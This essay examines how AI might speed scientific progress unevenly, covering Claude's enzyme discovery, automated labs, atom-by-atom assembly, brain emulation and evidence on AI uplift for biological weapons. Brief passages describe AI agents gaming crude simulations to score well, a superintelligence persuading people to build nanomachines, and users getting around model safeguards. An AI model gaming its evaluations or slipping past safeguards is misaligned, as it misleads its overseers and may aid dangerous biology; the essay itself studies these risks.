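In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's team asked the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents worked without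 human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions. They picked out about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent made the discovery during a detour from the main search, when it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noticed a repeating pattern like the one in CRISPR.

The next steps were slower. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still listed the function as unknown two weeks after the announcement, a period more than 15 times as long as the search. Credit for the discovery is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its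 own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude.

Protein design shows the same imbalance, and the measurements are better. Anthropic had two Claude models design small proteins that bind to 15 target proteins, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and for 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design worked. Each design session lasted 24 or 48 hours, whereas a specialist needs weeks or months per target. The laboratory tests still took weeks. If design and testing had each taken four weeks before, cutting design to two days would shorten the project from 56 days to 30, less than a twofold speedup.

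### Laboratory biology

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is an attempt to speed up the experiments themselves. *Nature* published the work in November 2026, and *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. A user asks for an experiment in plain language. One AI agent plans the procedure, with help from others that search the literature, suggest improvements and keep track of chemicals. Another agent writes the code that controls the instruments, and another runs the experiment, checks the result and reports to the planner. The agents control each machine through a few simple commands. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command for setting the temperature and another for starting.

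In one test, the agents had to improve a method that uses an enzyme to build DNA one letter at a time. They chose a different washing solution, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. The yield for each added letter rose from 93% to 98%, about what human experts had achieved. Because the losses multiply with each letter, that gain would raise the share of complete 100-letter strands from less than 0.1% to about 13%.

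The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but the yield fell and they stopped. AutoDNA saved time by sharing instruments well, not by speeding up the chemistry. Running two similar procedures together cut 1,435 minutes of work to 399, a 3.6-fold gain, though the figure in the published paper is 3.2-fold, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026).

AutoDNA can also carry out very long procedures. It used 11,382 hardware operations to store a digital message in DNA and read it back exactly. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments also involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, so they did not have to wait for anything to grow.

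OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided growth times in another way. They had GPT-5 design experiments for cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and made the protein about 40% cheaper than the previous benchmark. This is close to an ideal case for automation, because robots can test many mixtures at once and a single number measures success.

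Less standard experiments can take a long time to prepare. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer may need weeks to turn an idea into steps that a laboratory robot can perform (PNNL, 2026). AutoDNA's code-writing agent does similar work, so this delay will probably shrink sooner than most others.

### Materials

Materials scientists don't have to wait for organisms to grow or recruit volunteers, so their field should be able to speed up more than laboratory biology. Prediction is already far ahead of testing. Tomašev and colleagues note that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but checking a prediction takes heavy computation, and then somebody has to make and measure the material. Some ingredients, such as rare earth elements, are scarce or come from only a few countries.

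Fast testing can also give wrong answers. In 2023, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, which led to a correction. Estimates of speedup should therefore include the time needed to check the results.

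### Drug development

New drugs face all six bottlenecks. Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug roughly doubles every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), in contrast to Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. One estimate puts the cost at $2.6 billion per drug, and a promising molecule may still need a decade of testing.

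AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that went from discovery to a lung fibrosis drug candidate ready for preclinical work in 18 months, which usually takes at least five or six years. To illustrate with round numbers, if a drug needs five years before human trials and eight years of trials, cutting the first five years to 18 months makes that stage more than three times faster. The total falls from 13 years to 9.5, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times faster.

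Better medicine could make trials harder to run. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to find treatments for ever more specific groups of patients. Fewer people would then be eligible for each trial, and many trials already run late or stop early because too few volunteers enroll or stay.

These limits also affect the debate about order because they slow some technologies more than others. A vaccine needs trials and approval but a biological weapon does not, so slow trials delay protection more than attack.

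### Can researchers get around the slow steps?

The speedup formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but researchers can sometimes shorten or skip them. The benefit of doing so becomes very large once everything else is fast. In the 36-month project, making thinking and laboratory work another ten times faster would shorten the fastest version only from 3.6 months to 3.1, whereas halving the biological waiting would shorten it to 2.1. Automated researchers would therefore have good reason to work on reducing the waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out such changes of method and accept that this limits the gains they report.

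Simulation is the most ambitious option. Researchers already use it to study how drugs bind to proteins and whether a new battery material will be stable. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude, and that AI agents are particularly good at finding flaws that let them score well without solving the real problem. They recommend using simulations as filters to discard poor candidates before anyone tests them. A good filter saves a lot of laboratory capacity, but it doesn't shorten the final test of the candidates that pass.

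Existing data could replace some experiments too. For example, researchers may find signs in health records that an old drug works against a second disease. But patients who took the drug may differ from those who did not, so the records alone are rarely enough to show that the drug caused any improvement.

Better choices of what to test also help. At the usual success rate of 10–15%, a laboratory has to test about 67 to 100 protein designs to find ten that bind. Claude's best rate, 35%, cuts that to 29. The higher rate saves money but little time if the laboratory tests all the designs at once, but it saves weeks when it makes a second round unnecessary. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works, but the trial must still last long enough for the benefits and side effects to appear.

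Robots make laboratory capacity cheaper, which can save time even when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If each result could lead to any of ten next experiments, a laboratory can run all ten alongside the current one and skip a round of waiting. But each further round needs ten times as many experiments, so working three rounds ahead takes 1,111 experiments instead of four. This approach also doesn't work when the next experiment needs a physical product of the current one, such as a modified mouse.

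Finally, some delays involve hardly any work. In a test of chemical analysis, Claude processed a sample's raw data in 23 minutes. The commercial laboratory that had made the measurements produced its own report four days after Claude's. Its staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum, and most of the four days was time in a queue. Automation can remove this kind of delay without any advance in science.

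Together, these methods should speed up materials research and laboratory biology considerably. They help much less with human trials, where the remaining delays come from the human body and from rules that protect volunteers.

### How uneven acceleration can reverse an order

Suppose one technology is 10 years away at the old pace and another is 30 years away. If AI speeds up work on the nearer one 3-fold and on the more distant one 20-fold, the nearer one takes 3.3 years and the more distant one takes 1.5. The order reverses, and the gap shrinks from 20 years to less than two. In general, the more distant technology arrives first if the ratio of its speedup to the other's is greater than the ratio of their original times, which here is three.

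Speedups can differ this much between fields even if AI is no better in one than in another. Suppose the nearer technology has the 50%, 30% and 20% shares from the invented example above and the more distant one has the 60%, 35% and 5% shares. The nearer one then takes 2.17 years and the more distant one 2.10, so the more distant one arrives about a month earlier despite starting 20 years behind. If unavoidable waiting takes up 6% of the more distant technology's time instead of 5%, and laboratory work 34% instead of 35%, that technology takes 2.39 years and comes second again. To predict the order here, a forecaster would have to know the share of waiting to within a percentage point.

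The more AI speeds up research, the less the original forecasts matter. In this example, the nearer technology involves two years of unavoidable waiting (20% of 10 years) and the more distant one 18 months (5% of 30 years). As thinking and laboratory work become nearly instant, only those waits remain, and the technology with the shorter wait comes first, however much thinking it once needed. We can't work out how long that wait is from forecasts of when a technology would have arrived without AI, and it is especially hard to estimate for technologies nobody has built, such as general assemblers and brain emulations.

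## Where would nanotechnology and brain emulation fall in a compressed sequence?

Work so far on general assemblers and brain emulations at least shows what remains to be done. Part of it is measurement and construction, and the rest is thinking, such as developing designs and theories, which AI would speed up most.

### Drexler's proposal and its critics

In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building complex objects by mechanically holding molecules in exact positions, so that they react only where the designer wants. Ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions. In 1986 he called a device that could do this an assembler and, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, wrote that it "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". His *Nanosystems* (1992) added a detailed technical analysis. Since 2004, he has emphasised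 desktop "nanofactories" over microscopic robots that copy themselves. A nanofactory could be useful without containing anything that could replicate in the wild, so the replicators Bostrom feared need not arrive with the first assemblers.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated Drexler in print in the early 2000s. Smalley objected that a chemical reaction involves many atoms near the reaction site, and that there is no room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He added that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom bonded to one might not come off. Drexler replied that assemblers would move whole reactive molecules instead of gripping atoms one by one, much as the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, does. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out much of what Drexler wanted to build.

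In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a committee of the US National Academies did not rule out assemblers. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but the committee thought nobody could reliably predict a real system's error rates, speed or energy efficiency. A calculation may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket, which was sound, though the first satellite came 54 years later.

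### Atom-by-atom assembly in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has now produced a demonstration of this sort. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they place carbon on silicon two atoms at a time, at 4 kelvin (−269 °C):

1. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, which leaves two reactive sites.
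2. A "tool" molecule standing on a second silicon surface holds a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine cap. A higher voltage knocks the cap off.
3. With the voltage off, the team brings the surfaces together and pulls them apart again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time. After each approach they take an image, and they stop when it shows that the carbon has moved.

The largest pattern has nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. The team also attached a second pair to one already in place, which made a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. The success rate over 351 attempts ranged from 84% to 97%, depending on the step.

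Smalley's objections fail for this reaction. The tool released the carbon, and the team needed neither water nor many manipulators. But imperfect control caused errors. In nine attempts, the tool removed a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of depositing its carbon.

This is still very far from an assembler. A diamond cube 10 nanometres wide contains about 176,000 atoms, or 88,000 placements at two atoms each. Without repairs, a 50% chance of building a perfect cube would require no more than one error in about 127,000 placements, and the current rate is about one in 15. Speed is a bigger problem. At one pair of atoms per second, a single machine would need about 800 trillion years to place a gram of carbon. Useful production would need an enormous number of machines working in parallel, and the only plausible way to get them is for assemblers to build more assemblers. At present, the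 team uses each tool molecule once and then switches to a fresh one.

Nanotechnology still needs theoretical work, including reaction sequences for solid three-dimensional objects and a design for a machine that can make its own parts. It also needs measurements of side reactions and error rates for every new step. Construction is the least developed part, because each generation of tools has to build the next.

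### The route through proteins

In his original paper, Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins, since living cells are already full of molecular machines. This route makes construction much easier because a laboratory can order DNA that encodes a new protein, and cells will make enormous numbers of copies of that protein.

By 2006, according to the National Research Council, researchers had fitted a rotating motor protein with a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again. Many biotechnologists expected modified biological systems to become the basis of future manufacturing. Protein design has since improved a lot, as the Claude-designed proteins that bound 14 of 15 targets show. But a protein that sticks to a target is much simpler than a machine that positions reactive molecules. Proteins are also soft, so protein machines would at some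 point have to build stiffer ones out of other materials, which nobody has demonstrated.

### Could a superintelligence skip most of the experiments?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known shortcut to nanotechnology in 2008. In his scenario, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, orders suitable DNA from commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that follows instructions, and that machine builds a better one. The argument is that physicists already know the laws governing atoms at this scale, so a good enough mind with enough computing power could do most of the testing in simulation. On this view, nanotechnology is among the fields that AI would speed up most, along with mathematics and software.

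Cowie and colleagues' results partly support both sides. For the transfer to work, the bond between carbon and tool has to break before the bond between carbon and silicon. Calculations on small stand-in molecules gave strengths of 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, which are nearly equal but slightly favour the wrong outcome. A fuller simulation of the tool and surface together showed the right bond breaking. Better computation helped, but the experiment established how reliably the reaction works. One recurring failure in the last step still has two possible explanations, and the team says it needs further work to distinguish them.

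The dispute is about how many rounds of building and testing a general assembler would take. If it takes 40 rounds of a month each, the work lasts more than three years, however fast the designer thinks. If simulation cuts the rounds to ten and robots cut each round to a week, it takes ten weeks. Nobody has good evidence for either number of rounds. A superintelligence would surely need fewer rounds than people do, but it would have to work through several generations of untested machines, which could fail in unexpected ways. Yudkowsky's scenario requires nearly all of these machines to work on the first or second attempt.

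### Mapping a brain's wiring

Brain emulation has a clearer path. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides it into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model with a real or virtual body. In the report's terms, a simulation only has to match what a brain does, while an emulation must do so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out.

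To make a wiring diagram of a brain, or connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading has been the most laborious step. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. The table applies those rates to whole brains. The human figure, however, comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong that assumes only 3.5 hours per neuron, so it is probably too low.

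| Brain | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Proofreading by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | |
| Male fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete in 2026 | 55,000–83,000 hours |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small parts only | 2.8 billion hours |
| Human | 86 billion | Small parts only | 300 billion hours |

Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the fly map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. The map includes 125 million connections and took ten years, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*. At roughly $100 per neuron, Schons's figure for recent work on small animals, a map of that size costs about $17 million.

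The largest mouse dataset, from the MICrONS project, covers a cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the brain. It contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections, and the programme cost roughly $100 million. Proofreading is still under way. At that price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost $50 billion, though much of the $100 million went into developing methods.

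Those methods are improving quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Another method swells brain tissue to about 20 times its size so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour. An 80-fold cut alone would leave $90–260 million of proofreading, so the $100 million estimate also depends on the barcodes working. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems more realistic.

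### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for 40 years and still cannot emulate the worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it shows little about how strongly each one responds or how hormones and other chemicals change its behaviour. To learn this, researchers need recordings from living brains, preferably from the same animal whose brain they later map.

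Recording brain activity lags far behind mapping brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has captured every electrical pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. In worms, the most anyone has recorded is about half the neurons, in an animal that could not move. In mice, researchers can record a million neurons about 20 times a second. Schons's target for a whole mouse brain is 14 billion measurements a second, which is 700 times that rate. The target for a human brain is about 860,000 times the current mouse rate. The best dataset that pairs recordings with a scan of the same brain comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded 70,000 of its neurons and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019.

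Without such recordings, a convincing demonstration can mean very little. In 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly, with more than 125,000 neurons controlling a virtual body. Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues used the wiring of a worm to make the same kind of virtual fly walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that both teams used machine learning to connect the brain model to the legs, and that this can produce a realistic walk from almost any network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, agreed that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

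Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show it. Researchers on a new Stanford project plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. A model trained this way could match the data and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

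Learning may be the hardest part of brain emulation. Most models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they cannot form memories. To find the rules by which connections change over hours and days, researchers would have to observe the same connections repeatedly, but the methods that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue. According to the LessWrong memo, researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million. No one knows how many an emulation needs, and the neurons for each batch of experiments take one to three months to mature.

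The intellectual work left for brain emulation is mostly developing neuron-tracing software and a theory that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure. AI could soon finish the software, but the theory depends on measurements that nobody has made. Brain emulation also requires a large but fairly ordinary construction effort, mainly to build microscopes, tissue-processing robots and computers.

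### How long after human-level AI?

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first human model to combine data from many people rather than copy one person, so it would not be an upload in Bostrom's sense.

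The memo estimates that, once human-level AI exists, emulating a person would take at least about a year, or six months if everything works the first time. The human scan alone would need 16,000 microscopes running for a year. Manufacturers now make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, and at 300 a year, 16,000 would take 53 years. According to the memo, production could easily be made much larger because the instruments are simple. That may be right, but expanding production would still take time. The scan also destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it failed to record an important molecule cannot scan that brain again. Careful researchers would want to emulate several mice successfully first, and perhaps monkeys.

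Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another and on the chemistry of real tissue. The memo's year is best read as close to a minimum. Between two and ten years after AI can replace researchers seems a fair range, and it could be longer if the learning rules turn out to be complicated. (Claude wrote most of the memo's cost appendices, another reason to treat its numbers as rough.)

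### What would an emulation add?

The older debate treated emulation as an alternative to AI. Many of its arguments change if human-level AI arrives first:

| Older argument | If human-level AI comes first |
|---|---|
| Emulation offers a slower, better-understood route to superintelligence | Lapses, because AI has already taken another route |
| Work on emulation could produce unsafe brain-inspired AI | Mostly lapses, though brain research could still improve existing AI |
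| Starting with emulation means facing a second transition, to AI | Lapses, because the transition to AI has already begun |
| Nanotechnology should come early because it makes uploading easier | Lapses as a reason for delaying AI, though it would still help uploading |
| Emulations would inherit human motives | Survives in a weaker form |

Compression could make emulation and AI arrive close together in time, which *Superintelligence 27* lists as one of the conditions for promoting emulation. But AI would come first, which removes most of the benefit of promoting emulation.

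Emulations would also be poor value as workers. The memo estimates that an emulation would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips, costing $40,000 an hour, and would think at most about five times faster than a person. That works out at $8,000 or more for an hour's worth of human thought, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The estimate assumes a detailed model of every neuron. If a much simpler model were enough and the cost fell a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, an emulation would be cheaper than the professional but would still have to compete with AI designed for the work.

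The remaining reason to want emulation is that it could reproduce a particular person. Some people would want this as a way to survive death. A group might also want copies of people it trusts to help oversee AI, or a working example of human values to study. The memo argues that researchers can already interview living people and that language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. It also argues that small errors in the emulation's learning rules might change a person as long-term drug use does, so the copy might not share the motives that made the original trustworthy. This last point is the strongest, because those motives are the reason for making the copy. According to the memo, emulations would have a real safety role only if the world stopped developing AI further for long enough to build them. It puts the chance that this happens and emulations prove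 useful at about 1%.

### A likely order

Both technologies will very probably arrive after automated researchers, which OpenAI hopes to have by 2028. Even optimistic forecasts for human emulation without AI's help point to the 2040s, and the best atom-by-atom assembly has placed 18 atoms in one pattern. From there, the likeliest order is:

1. More capable protein machines and small atomically precise structures, which already exist in simple forms.
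2. Emulations of flies or larval zebrafish.
3. A general assembler.
4. An emulation of a particular person.

The order of the last two technologies, the nanotechnological assembler and brain emulation, is very uncertain, with perhaps a 60% chance that the assembler comes first. Emulation has a known procedure, whereas nobody knows how many generations of tools it would take to get from today's experiments to an assembler. If the obstacles to an assembler can't be overcome, emulation would come first. But governments and companies would have strong economic and military reasons to pay for assemblers, and much weaker ones to pay for emulations once AI can do the same work. Assemblers could make brain scanning much easier, so emulation might follow soon after them, but emulating a brain would do little to speed up work on assemblers.

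Two results would justify changing these odds. If one molecular tool built another that worked, the hardest part of building an assembler would start to look solvable. If a worm emulation correctly predicted the animal's responses in experiments not used to build the model, human emulation would look much more like a problem of scale.

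## Is dangerous biotechnology arriving before transformative AI?

Dangerous biotechnology may come before automated researchers, although assemblers and brain emulations will very probably come after them. AI systems that cannot yet replace a researcher can still help people do biology, and some of that help would be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If this raises biological risk before AI can do much to manage it, then part of the order Bostrom hoped to influence is already settled in a way he did not want.

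Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, plan experiments and suggest why one failed. They might let people with little training do what only specialists can do now, which could increase the number of people able to cause a disaster. Biological design models work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. They predict what a sequence will do, or propose new ones. A beginner would get little from one, but an expert might use it to create something more harmful than anything in nature.

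Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology, and the two largest groups design proteins and small drug-like molecules. Many such tools are free for anyone to copy and change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

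### Tests of expert knowledge

The best-known measure of what assistants know is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped develop it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that exam-style questions miss a major part of laboratory work: working out what went wrong and what to do next. Each question in the test lists several statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. A random guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and almost never with ten.

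Virologists scored 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities. They could look things up but could not use AI or ask colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, which put it ahead of 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

The test measures the quality of advice on a well-posed question. An expert wrote each question, chose the relevant details and used the right technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice which details matter, describe them and recognise a bad answer.

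*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of this knowledge novices could extract. It gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

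All of this work took place at a computer. The tests are also becoming less useful for measuring progress. In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find that many test tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers consider relevant to real-world risks.

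### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

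Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report how many completed the three core tasks. Almost everyone had expected more successes, and a clear advantage for AI:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and expert forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
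| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Nine successes are too few to settle much, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures slightly favour AI. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model combining all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The best guess is that the AI models tested gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

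Part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results comes from how novices use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show the physical technique.

But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks, looking at a planning step that needs no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step, 31 made their last laboratory attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Twelve of the other 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60.

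If better models had given all 60 a workable plan and the 41% rate had held, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, some failures that looked like clumsiness came from bad advice, which is easier to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that new trials could show more uplift.

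### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported the first complete genomes designed by AI. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, and took a small, harmless and well-studied phage as their template. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. Each of the 16 had 67 to 392 mutations that its nearest natural relative lacks. *Science* published the work in August 2026.

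The experiment shows that a model can design working variants of a known virus, which is hard because the genes in this phage overlap. It does not show that a model can invent a virus from scratch or give one a chosen dangerous property. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, objected that the researchers had not compared Evo with simpler methods, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Chan and colleagues add that such models' working designs stay close to known sequences, and that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then tested it.

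Nobody knows how long that will remain true. In Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND says researchers can't tell whether early signs of an ability to design viruses mean the full ability is six months, a year, or more away.

### What the latest models can do

Anthropic's system cards, which report on its models' abilities and risks, separate the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons from the ability to help make new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having the first ability but not the second, though it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic again concluded that its model, now Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists needed to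 make a new weapon.

A company that assesses its own product has a stake in the result, so outside assessments are valuable. Besides running its tests on GPT-5.5, SecureBio had three biologists question the model for about 22 hours. The model usually refused practical help with dangerous work but would discuss concepts, which probably hinders novices more than experts. When one biologist described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those of an unpublished study. SecureBio considers help with experts' planning a critical concern.

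SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 tasks that involved operating biological design tools. The model refused so often that its ability was hard to measure, although it sometimes refused and then supplied part of the answer. These tasks matter because an assistant that can run design tools for its user might give someone without expert training some of an expert's capabilities.

Evidence of actual misuse also points to trained people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic disrupted five cases in which users might have been advancing biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable, which scientists also do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic does not regard the cases as signs of an imminent threat, but it concludes that researchers linked to "state actors of concern"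 routinely get around its access controls.

The big laboratory trial therefore tested the people probably least able to use AI's help. A trained biologist can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. States and large groups already have experts, so AI might improve their abilities by a smaller proportion, but Chan and colleagues point out that even a small improvement for these groups could matter more.

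### Reasons for doubt

The history of bioterrorism gives sceptics some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed to kill anyone with them. The FBI concluded that the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist with years of experience at an army biodefence laboratory. These cases suggest that intent and money are not enough without expertise. But there have been few serious attempts, and AI might now supply that expertise.

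Materials are another obstacle. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and most still failed. An attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and supplies without attracting attention. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that treats this as a good reason to restrict supplies. Restrictions on information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but they mostly can't stop a government, so other governments have to deter it instead.

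Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot trial, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that the main barrier for untrained people is often skill, not knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers very different things. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

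The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one in 15 of these participants completed the core tasks. Individual skills seem quite learnable, but having to carry out a long sequence of them is still a real barrier. It is a poor barrier to rely on for many years, because AI is improving fastest at the expert judgement that takes people longest to learn.

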